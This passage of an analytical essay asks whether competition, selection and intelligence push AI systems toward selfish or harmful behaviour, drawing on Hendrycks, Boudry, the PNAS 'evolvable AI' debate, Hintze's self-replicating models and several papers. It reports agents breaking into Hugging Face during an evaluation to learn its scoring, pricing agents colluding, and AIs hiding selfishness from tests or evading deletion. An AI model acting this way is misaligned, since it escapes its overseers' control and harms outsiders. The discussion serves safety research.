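If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an AI that set out to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines.

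Hendrycks has more hope for mechanisms that people would have to build: better incentives in training, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions through which cooperative agents band together against exploiters. His argument is therefore about what happens without such mechanisms.

### Can an AI care about people and still compete?

Even if selection favours evolutionary selfishness, it may not favour functional selfishness. Users and companies prefer to keep AI systems that seem to care about human welfare. If sincere concern makes an AI behave better, that AI will be copied more, just as parents who love their children may leave more descendants than parents who don't. An AI that only pretended to care would have to understand its situation, wait patiently and deceive people well. Developers might remove selfish systems before they could do all of this.

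One reply is that an AI that only pretends to care has more options than one that does care. It can act as a caring AI would when honesty benefits it, and cheat when cheating benefits it and nobody will notice. The philosopher David Hume called such a person a "sensible knave". Hendrycks describes a commercial version, an agent that avoids getting caught instead of avoiding crime. A caring AI has to give up some gains that come from harming others, so over enough generations the knave should outcompete it.

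How fast this would happen depends on how much the caring AI gives up. It could still bluff a competitor or break a harmless regulation, because caring about people doesn't require following rules rigidly. It would give up only the gains that hurt someone. If those gains are worth 1% of its fitness, the selection equation implies that developers have hundreds of generations to notice the knave, but far fewer if they are worth 10%.

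A caring AI could also compete ruthlessly until it had secured its position, then be generous. This would preserve its values, but people would get little benefit from them while the competition lasted, and it might never end. A more promising idea is that altruistic AIs could inspect one another's code and refuse to deal with cheats. Groups of altruists could then outcompete groups of cheats. But a language model's behaviour depends mostly on the billions of numbers it learned in training, not on the program that runs it, and neither people nor other AIs can yet interpret those numbers reliably. Unless that changes, a cheat could still get into a group of altruists.

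### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most breeds are meek and obedient because owners kill dogs that attack people or keep them from breeding. Domestication produces the traits breeders select for, which is also why pit bulls bred for fighting are aggressive.

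According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks switches between two definitions. He uses the minimal one to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions about selfishness that are reliable only for blind selection. So far, they say, people have controlled which AI systems get developed and released. For example, GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

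AI development differs from ordinary biological evolution in other ways. Engineers choose their changes with some idea of what each will do, and can redesign a whole system at once. They also borrow from competitors, so a model may have "ancestors" in several companies. Boudry and Friederich think these differences matter less than who does the selecting.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection and doubts that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is useful here, because the people in charge have little real choice. A manager who rejects the most competitive system on principle will lose to one who accepts it. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", even though people make every decision.

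The caged hens partly support both sides. Breeding from the best layers was domestication, yet it produced aggressive birds that nobody wanted. Human control therefore doesn't prevent selfishness if selfish individuals score higher on whatever people measure. But Muir needed that control to fix the problem, which he did by selecting whole families. Domestication makes it possible to correct a bad criterion, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the flaw, or that a company can correct it without falling behind rivals that don't.

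Boudry and Friederich agree that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness to pass the tests. They object that this explanation is nearly circular, because the AI must already be selfish to want to hide it. But every explanation by natural selection starts with a variant that arose some other way. A quirk of training could produce a slightly selfish model, which could then pass tests that missed its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich's stronger objection is that a Darwinian version needs selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers responding, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

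Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would become "feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed freely, if they began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. They would expect enough generations of blind selection to make such systems seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Some cases fall in between. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Harris (2026) has developed a mathematical model of a similar case in AI, in which programs create variation by designing their own descendants, while people keep partial control over selection by deciding how to share out limited computing resources.

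### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, they define "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to domestication and blind selection.

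Small ecosystems of this kind have existed for decades. In Tierra, a simulation described by Boudry, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. No person ranked them. Parasites evolved, then parasites of those parasites, along with deception and arms races. The programs posed no danger because Tierra ran in a closed environment, but it shows that digital replicators can evolve selfish behaviour without anyone intending it.

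The PNAS paper argues that AI research is moving towards that stage, though it doesn't claim that today's commercial AI has reached it. It also argues that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Three of its objections matter most here.

**Many people do the selecting.** When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify the model. The original developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, even with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the crops and dogs of medieval Europe without a central plan. They bred in many directions because they wanted different things, and he thinks the same variety makes it less likely that all AI will converge on selfishness.

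Boudry's reply works against convergence, but a harmful variety can do damage without taking over the whole population. The reply is also weaker if very different users all reward the same trait. A games company, a news site and a political campaign, for example, may all want people to keep looking at the screen. Boudry accepts that such selection could cause social harm and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to human intentions instead of blind evolution, which is a fair point about who is to blame but doesn't reduce the harm.

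**People select AI for intelligence.** Farmers select animals for milk or meat, which doesn't help the animals escape, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and although these now play far better than any grandmaster, they're no harder to control than they used to be.

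The chess comparison shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only make chess moves, however good it becomes, whereas general-purpose agents can write code and use the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. People had bred these agents, in Boudry's sense, and nothing suggests that they wanted power for its own sake, but their ability alone made them harder to control.

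**Imperfect containment breeds resistance.** An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and attempts to delete feral AI could have the same effect. Suppose there are a million feral copies, and ten of them happen to be good at hiding. Each sweep deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After two sweeps, about one ordinary copy and two or three hidden ones remain. The sweeps have deleted almost every copy, but the hidden share has risen from one in a hundred thousand to roughly seven in ten, and the hidden copies can now multiply.

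Boudry agrees with this objection. He finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and that it would be very hard to eradicate. But he disagrees about what would follow. He expects a long arms race that neither side wins permanently.

### What tests can't see

PNAS then published a short commentary by Boudry and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour (its phenotype). Tests of behaviour often miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 100,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failure. If people then use the model a billion times, they should expect about a thousand disasters.

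Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that AI may become opaque but observes that breeders have always worked with opaque systems. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. A breeder who misjudges a dog may get bitten, but can choose differently next time. Opaque breeding is tolerable when mistakes are that small, so the precedent offers little reassurance about AI systems whose first serious mistake could be enormous.

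They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which it could use to acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry answers that language models produce only the appearance of deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else survives more often and so spreads the genes for the pattern. He says a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

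This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, where he replied that deception lowers an AI's fitness because companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later versions. If so, deception does affect which models have successors, and a model whose deception goes unnoticed will do better than one that gets caught. Boudry is right that this isn't evidence that any current model has evolved to deceive. He also cites an argument that companies now compete to produce better-aligned models, which score higher on alignment tests. That is good news to the extent that the tests predict how models behave outside testing.

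The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, citing Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop whose prohibition he blames for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

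### Who selects in the Darwin Gödel Machine?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good test of the distinction, because the PNAS paper presents it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as ordinary breeding. It is a system of AI agents that write code, including their own. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a modified version, and runs the new version on a set of tests. Successful versions can then become parents. As the agents get better at coding, they get better at modifying themselves.

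Boudry asks who chose the tests. People chose both SWE-bench, which consists of bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a collection of programming exercises. An agent's score on these tests largely determines whether it produces offspring, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment. By the definition of domestication used here, Boudry is right, because people set the fitness criterion even though AI generates the variants.

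People are therefore doing the selecting, but they may not get the behaviour they want. A coding test rewards any behaviour that passes it, so an agent that found a way to fool the test would reproduce as successfully as one that fixed the bug. If the people in charge noticed, they could correct this, as Muir did with his hens. The Darwin Gödel Machine would become an ecosystem if its agents could obtain their own computing power and copy themselves regardless of their scores. Better coding skills might help them do that, so the concern raised in the PNAS paper remains even when people write the tests.

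### Language models that replicate themselves

Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have done so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this isn't yet evolution. In November 2026, an experimental study examined what more it would take for language models to evolve without a breeder.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, starts from a simple point: when a model copies its own file exactly, the copy contains nothing new. Selection could still favour one existing model over another if several different models were copying themselves, but it would have no new variants to work on. Hintze therefore built small models that reproduce in a more roundabout way:

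1. A model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes out a short computer program, which serves as its genome.
2. A sealed environment runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text.
3. The new model receives the same prompt and writes out the program again, sometimes with errors. The errors are mutations.

Claude Opus 5.5, an AI coding assistant, wrote the first genome. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal, because almost any random change breaks a computer program. When Hintze added text that the computer ignores, some errors became harmless. In one case "ever" turned into "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change.

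To find out whether selection could improve a self-copying model, Hintze deliberately designed one that copied itself badly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. He put 100 of these models in a population and gave each the same computing budget for its own training and for producing offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Accuracy rose, although nobody scored the models for it, because accurate copiers left more offspring that worked.

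An earlier version of the experiment ended in evolutionary suicide because of the criterion Hintze had chosen for selecting parents. Hintze selected them by how quickly they replicated, without checking that their offspring could also replicate. A mutant appeared that replicated extremely fast because it barely trained itself. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents, and in generation 18 the population died out because its offspring couldn't replicate.

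Hintze also gave some models extra content to carry. One lineage carried a small controller for a game in which it had to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. He selected for success at the game, and after 107 steps the controller played perfectly. Another lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, mostly through errors in the questions. One question, about the sport played at Wimbledon, now began with the word "Sporo". In general, selection doesn't maintain traits that make no difference to success. If an advanced AI went feral, its trained concern for people might therefore decay in the same way unless that concern helped it to spread, though this extrapolates from tiny models.

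Other methods of reproduction worked less well. Hintze let models copy their weights directly with small random changes, using 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The models improved slightly at the block game, from 50% to between 57% and 60%, and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve survived because a mutation turned the line of code that produced mutations into a comment, which the computer ignored. Models that copied themselves exactly then took over, because none of their offspring had fatal errors, and evolution stopped.

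Finally, he tested a real language model, one of the smallest at 0.6 billion parameters. It had to generate text to train a newly built model, its offspring. After about two days on a powerful rented processor, the offspring could reproduce the genome well, but its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Producing 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

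For now, a capable model can't easily combine copying that takes little compute with heritable variation, because copying a file produces an exact duplicate, while retraining introduces variation but takes a lot of compute and loses knowledge. Hintze did not test whether a model could copy its weights and then train the copy further on data that it also passes on. That would take far less compute than starting again, and he identifies it as the route that remains open. He also did not test whether replicating models become selfish towards people or one another. His results suggest that feral evolution is feasible today for small, narrow programs, and he warns that someone could select such a program for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

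### What markets and courts punish

As long as people choose which AI systems to keep, the effect of competition depends largely on what people penalise. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive alive, and regulators investigate accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

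These examples have features that AI may lack. A plane crash is immediate and impossible to hide, and many of the victims are the airline's own customers. A simple formula shows why this matters. A company profits from a harmful practice if

G > d × L

where G is what the practice earns, d is the chance that someone detects the harm and proves who caused it, and L is what the company then loses in fines, damages and customers. If a practice earns $10 million and getting caught costs $100 million, it pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. For a plane crash, d is close to 1. It is much lower if an AI manipulates people a little at a time, or if it harms strangers who never learn that an AI was involved.

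L is also capped, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can earn an extra $20 million by taking a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its value, or $10 million. The gamble would still be profitable on average even if the courts were certain to take everything the company had after a disaster. Markets and liability law therefore work best against harms that are visible and cost no more than the company responsible is worth. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that AI can cause so many kinds of harm that regulators will struggle to identify them all in advance.

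Companies and governments have a strong incentive to reject AI systems that turn on them, at least when they can detect the disobedience. Boudry argues, in his summary of the paper he wrote with Friederich, that even a state that wants killer robots doesn't want ones that kill their makers. Developers have a much weaker incentive to remove behaviour that harms outsiders.

Even when a penalty comes, it may fall on the company and leave the product in use. Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, let people chat with AI companions. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and on October 12, 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, October 2026). This sequence doesn't establish that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

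In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI (December 2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will keep running and user data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. TechSpot (November 2026), in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, had reported the officials' objections to selling users' conversations.

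In evolutionary terms, a company and its product can each survive without the other. Here the company has failed, but the service continues under a new owner. Leaving out minors' accounts changes how the service operates, and that could matter more for selection than the bankruptcy if the new owner keeps children off the platform and other makers of AI companions do the same.

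## Does greater intelligence reduce destructive choices?

Fines, lawsuits and lost customers restrain AI from outside. Many people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would restrain itself, because it would see that destruction is a bad idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives "intelligence" a usefully narrow meaning: skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. More of this skill might restrain an agent in three ways:

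- The agent makes fewer mistakes.
- It foresees that its victims will retaliate or stop trading with it.
- It understands why harming others is wrong.

Making fewer mistakes and foreseeing retaliation both reduce wasteful harm. Unfortunately, the same abilities can make profitable harm easier.

### When skill makes harm pay

As an agent gets better at reading instructions, it will less often erase its users' files because it misread one. Everyone benefits from this improvement, since nobody gained from the mistake. But an agent that breaks into a bank's computers also makes fewer mistakes as it improves, so its break-ins are more likely to succeed.

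Foresight has a similar problem. Suppose an agent can steal something worth 10 points. If the victim finds out, the agent has to give it back and also loses 40 points in retaliation and lost trade. Theft then pays on average only if the chance of going unnoticed is above 80%. Compare three agents:

| Agent | Real chance of going unnoticed | Its own estimate | Average result of stealing | Does it steal? |
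|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 90% | −15 | Yes |
| Foresighted | 50% | 50% | −15 | No |
| Foresighted and skilful | 90% | 90% | +5 | Yes |

Better foresight stops the careless agent from stealing, but theft becomes worthwhile again if the agent is skilled enough at hiding it. An agent could also become capable enough to do without the victim's trade, or to prevent the victim from retaliating, which would lower the 40-point penalty.

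Intelligence also helps agents find honest plans. If the skilful agent could earn 6 points by trading with its victim instead of robbing it, trading would be the better choice. Greater intelligence therefore reduces profitable harm if it improves the honest options faster than the dishonest ones, which will vary by situation.

### Any goal with almost any intelligence

Moral understanding would be a more dependable restraint, since it wouldn't disappear when the agent became able to escape punishment. The main reason to doubt that intelligence brings good goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on an island and calculating the digits of pi forever.

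The "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might be very hard. The thesis could be true even if nearly every intelligent AI happened to be kind, because it means only that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness.

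Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with humanlike values. Language models have made this less obvious because they learn a great deal about human values from their training text, although learning about those values is different from adopting them.

### Would an intelligent AI discover morality and act on it?

The moral-convergence objection to the orthogonality thesis rests on a hope, which Hendrycks doubted, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is right and act on it. If this were true, agents would come to share good goals as they became more intelligent, whatever goals they started with.

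The step from knowing what is right to doing it is the most doubtful. David Hume held that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. On his view, an AI could correctly believe that fraud is wrong and have no inclination to avoid it. A con artist may understand exactly why victims feel betrayed and use that understanding to choose victims more effectively.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom doesn't need it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, the orthogonality thesis could survive in several ways:

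- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief.
- High intelligence might not lead the agent to acquire such beliefs.
- The agent's mind might be so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer kind of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and thought him irrational. But the man could still plan very well, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI could plan very well but lack whatever faculty a person needs to grasp moral truths.

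Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" leaves out moral insight, so he comes close to winning the argument by definition. It is still the right definition for predicting harm, because a system that planned very well but had no moral insight would be dangerous whether or not we called it rational. A defender of moral convergence would have to show that such a system is impossible, or at least that training is unlikely to produce one.

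An agent might also deliberately avoid moral reflection. If it expects reflection to change its final goals, it has a reason not to reflect, because it would then stop pursuing its present ones. Bostrom gives some exceptions. An agent might want to become more compassionate. Or it might lose valuable deals because nobody trusts it, and so make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. In the second case, a selfish agent would choose to become really trustworthy for selfish reasons. But its partners would need to be able to inspect its goals, and people can't yet do that reliably with a language model.

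### Does the urge to dominate come from evolution?

More optimistic writers agree that goals are separate from intelligence, but see this as a reason to worry less about advanced AI. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because both evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker argues that fearing a takeover by intelligent machines is like fearing that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles.

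In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct unless someone gives it one. Their best evidence is that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight over access to mates. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

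This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence by itself creates a lust for power. But if goals are separate from intelligence, an intelligent AI won't automatically want to protect people either. And an agent with no urge to dominate can still do serious harm if harm helps it get what it wants.

Stuart Russell pressed this point with LeCun and Zador in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and can disable the person who might switch it off. LeCun replied that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Zador added that killing people would be a bad plan for the robot, because other people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves.

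Zador again argued from foresight. He accepted that this argument doesn't apply to an all-powerful robot, though he thought such a robot would have many other ways to protect itself. LeCun relied on the designers' competence, rather than the AI's intelligence, to prevent destructive behaviour. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell seized on this because it meant that a large company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example also supports LeCun's position, because Facebook was able to change the objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence.

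Pinker thinks an AI brilliant enough to turn the world into paperclips couldn't be foolish enough to misunderstand a request for paperclips, because intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and interpreting people's intentions. This is persuasive about misunderstandings, since an AI that is trying to do what we meant will do better as it gets better at working that out. But an AI can only balance the goals it has, so one whose only goal is to make paperclips could understand that we'd object and still make them.

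The evolutionary argument also assumes that AI will stay outside natural selection. Boudry and Friederich's feral systems would be an exception. Language models may already be a partial exception, because they learn by imitating people, whose drives natural selection shaped.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that this is a skewed view of evolution and questions whether a machine can want anything. Harari's generalisation is too broad, since plenty of organisms survive without deceiving anyone.

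### How intelligent people play repeated games

Experiments on people can test the argument from foresight directly. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave university students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play games for money. The researchers put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others, without telling them why. A total of 792 people took part across all versions of the experiment, some of which sorted people by personality.

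The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points per round, and mutual defection earned each 25. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. After each match, each player met a new, anonymous partner.

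The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Much of the gap arose because players in the lower-scoring groups more often defected just after both sides had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately but lost them 23 in every later round if their partner stopped cooperating.

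The higher scorers seem to have cooperated because they were better at sticking to a profitable strategy, not because they were kinder. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and the higher scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a defection. Sorting people by agreeableness had only a temporary effect on cooperation, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted.

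The advantage disappeared in several other games:

- **A shorter prisoner's dilemma.** When the chance of another round fell from 75% to 50%, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual high-scoring session.
- **Stag Hunt.** Each player earns most when both cooperate, so nobody is tempted to defect. Both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so.
- **Battle of the Sexes.** Two players need to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and can solve the problem by taking turns. The higher scorers learned to do this slightly faster, but the difference was not significant.

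The payoffs help to explain the results of the shorter game. For a player choosing between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, cooperating is the better choice in the longer game, where the chance of another round is 75%, if there is at least a 16% chance that the partner will also cooperate until betrayed. In the shorter game, where the chance of another round is 50%, that figure rises to about 38%. Cooperation can still work there, but it requires more trust, and more intelligent players didn't reliably show that trust.

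Intelligence therefore helped when taking a small immediate gain put a larger future one at risk. Proto and colleagues found the same pattern in a fourth game, where a player could gain 4 points by breaking a compromise.

AI systems and people will often differ in ability, so mixed groups may be a better guide than groups of similar ability. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found more cooperation overall when people of different ability played together than when they played with people of similar ability. In mixed groups, people with lower intelligence scores did better and those with higher scores did worse, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the more intelligent players were exploiting the others.

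The players didn't know their partners' scores, though. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed the scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew the partners were less able. In one version of Battle of the Sexes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

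Even these experiments leave out the situation that worries people most, in which an agent is intelligent enough to take away others' ability to punish it. In the experiments, the partner could always punish a defection in the next round, however intelligent the player was.

### Do capable models pursue the wrong goal or just blunder?

An AI that harms people while consistently pursuing a bad goal calls for different precautions from one that behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common in language models by giving them the same task many times. They split the errors into two parts:

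error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its total error is the same. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

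Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on almost every attempt.

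Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more erratic, though about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case, the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models.

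The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

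Averaging several attempts made the models less erratic, because averaging ten answers cuts variance to a tenth and leaves bias unchanged. An AI acting in the world often can't take ten actions and average them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The blogger RobertM replies in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. He also points out that the measure is a ratio, so a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never makes a mistake. The tests would also miss a model that hid a harmful goal by behaving well during testing. A respondent from the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing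 overstated the implications for superintelligence.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit that matters more for profitable harm. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the models had little opportunity to pursue a badly chosen objective. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, this would become the main source of bias as models improve, because other errors would shrink. A more capable model would then make fewer blunders and pursue the wrong objective more consistently. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored, look more like an example of this than like an industrial accident.

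### Training for a world that doesn't react

A model could competently pursue a reasonable objective and still cause harm because people and other AI systems respond to what it does. In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, imagine AI agents that book restaurants. The agents learn to make phantom bookings to get their users as many confirmed seats as possible, and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Although each system does its job well, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

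Trivedi and colleagues blame a "solipsistic" approach to building AI, which makes three assumptions:

- The world behaves the same way whatever the AI does.
- Conditions after release will match those in training.
- Other people and AI systems are part of the scenery, to be predicted like the weather.

In the formula for an optimal policy, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Standard training treats P as fixed. Once people notice how an AI behaves, they change their own behaviour, so P depends on the AI's policy. A policy that was optimal in training may then perform poorly.

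Trivedi and colleagues call aggressive optimisation "self-undermining" because people adapt to it, which can erase the patterns it relies on. Suppose a pricing system learns from old records that customers rarely leave after a 5% price rise, and starts raising prices every month. Customers learn to shop around, and the old pattern disappears. A more capable system would find more patterns to exploit and give people stronger reasons to adapt, so greater intelligence could make the problem worse.

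Trivedi and colleagues doubt that an AI could solve this problem by predicting how others will react, because no historical data show how people behave around a system that has never existed. People also respond to being predicted, and the number of possible combinations of responses is enormous. Even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough, they argue, because people resist or abandon arrangements they had no say in.

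In this argument, "cooperation" means the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones. A solipsistic superintelligence could fail at this without being hostile, by treating everyone's reactions as noise.

They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative AI without deliberate design. Selection favours cooperation when parties meet repeatedly, can identify one another, and can punish cheats before the damage accumulates. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain an agent or relaunch it under another name. Pricing agents built on language models have also learned to keep prices high together, a form of cooperation that comes at customers' expense.

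The argument convincingly explains why training in a fixed world prepares an AI poorly for one that reacts to it, but is less convincing as a reason to think that exploitation will defeat itself. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update an AI in days, while laws, skills and habits take months or years to change. An AI could therefore exploit a pattern, keep the gains and move on before people adapted, and victims who never discovered what had happened wouldn't adapt at all.

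People can't foresee everyone's reactions either, but they cooperate partly by adjusting as they go. An AI that kept learning from the people it dealt with might do the same. To find out, Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems against people and programs that change their strategies in response. They say no existing test meets all their requirements, which include opponents that adapt in realistic ways and scores that researchers can compare across systems.

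## What Richard Sutton has said about evil, cooperation and AI

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that AI systems will cooperate unless people design them to. Sutton is more hopeful. He thinks a good future will come from people and machines with different goals cooperating without anyone in charge. It is therefore odd that some people attribute to him the view that evil is optimal.

The attribution to Sutton can't be traced. The written accounts of his main talks on AI and society don't contain the phrase, and the opinions they report suggest the opposite view.

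### Where the phrase might have come from

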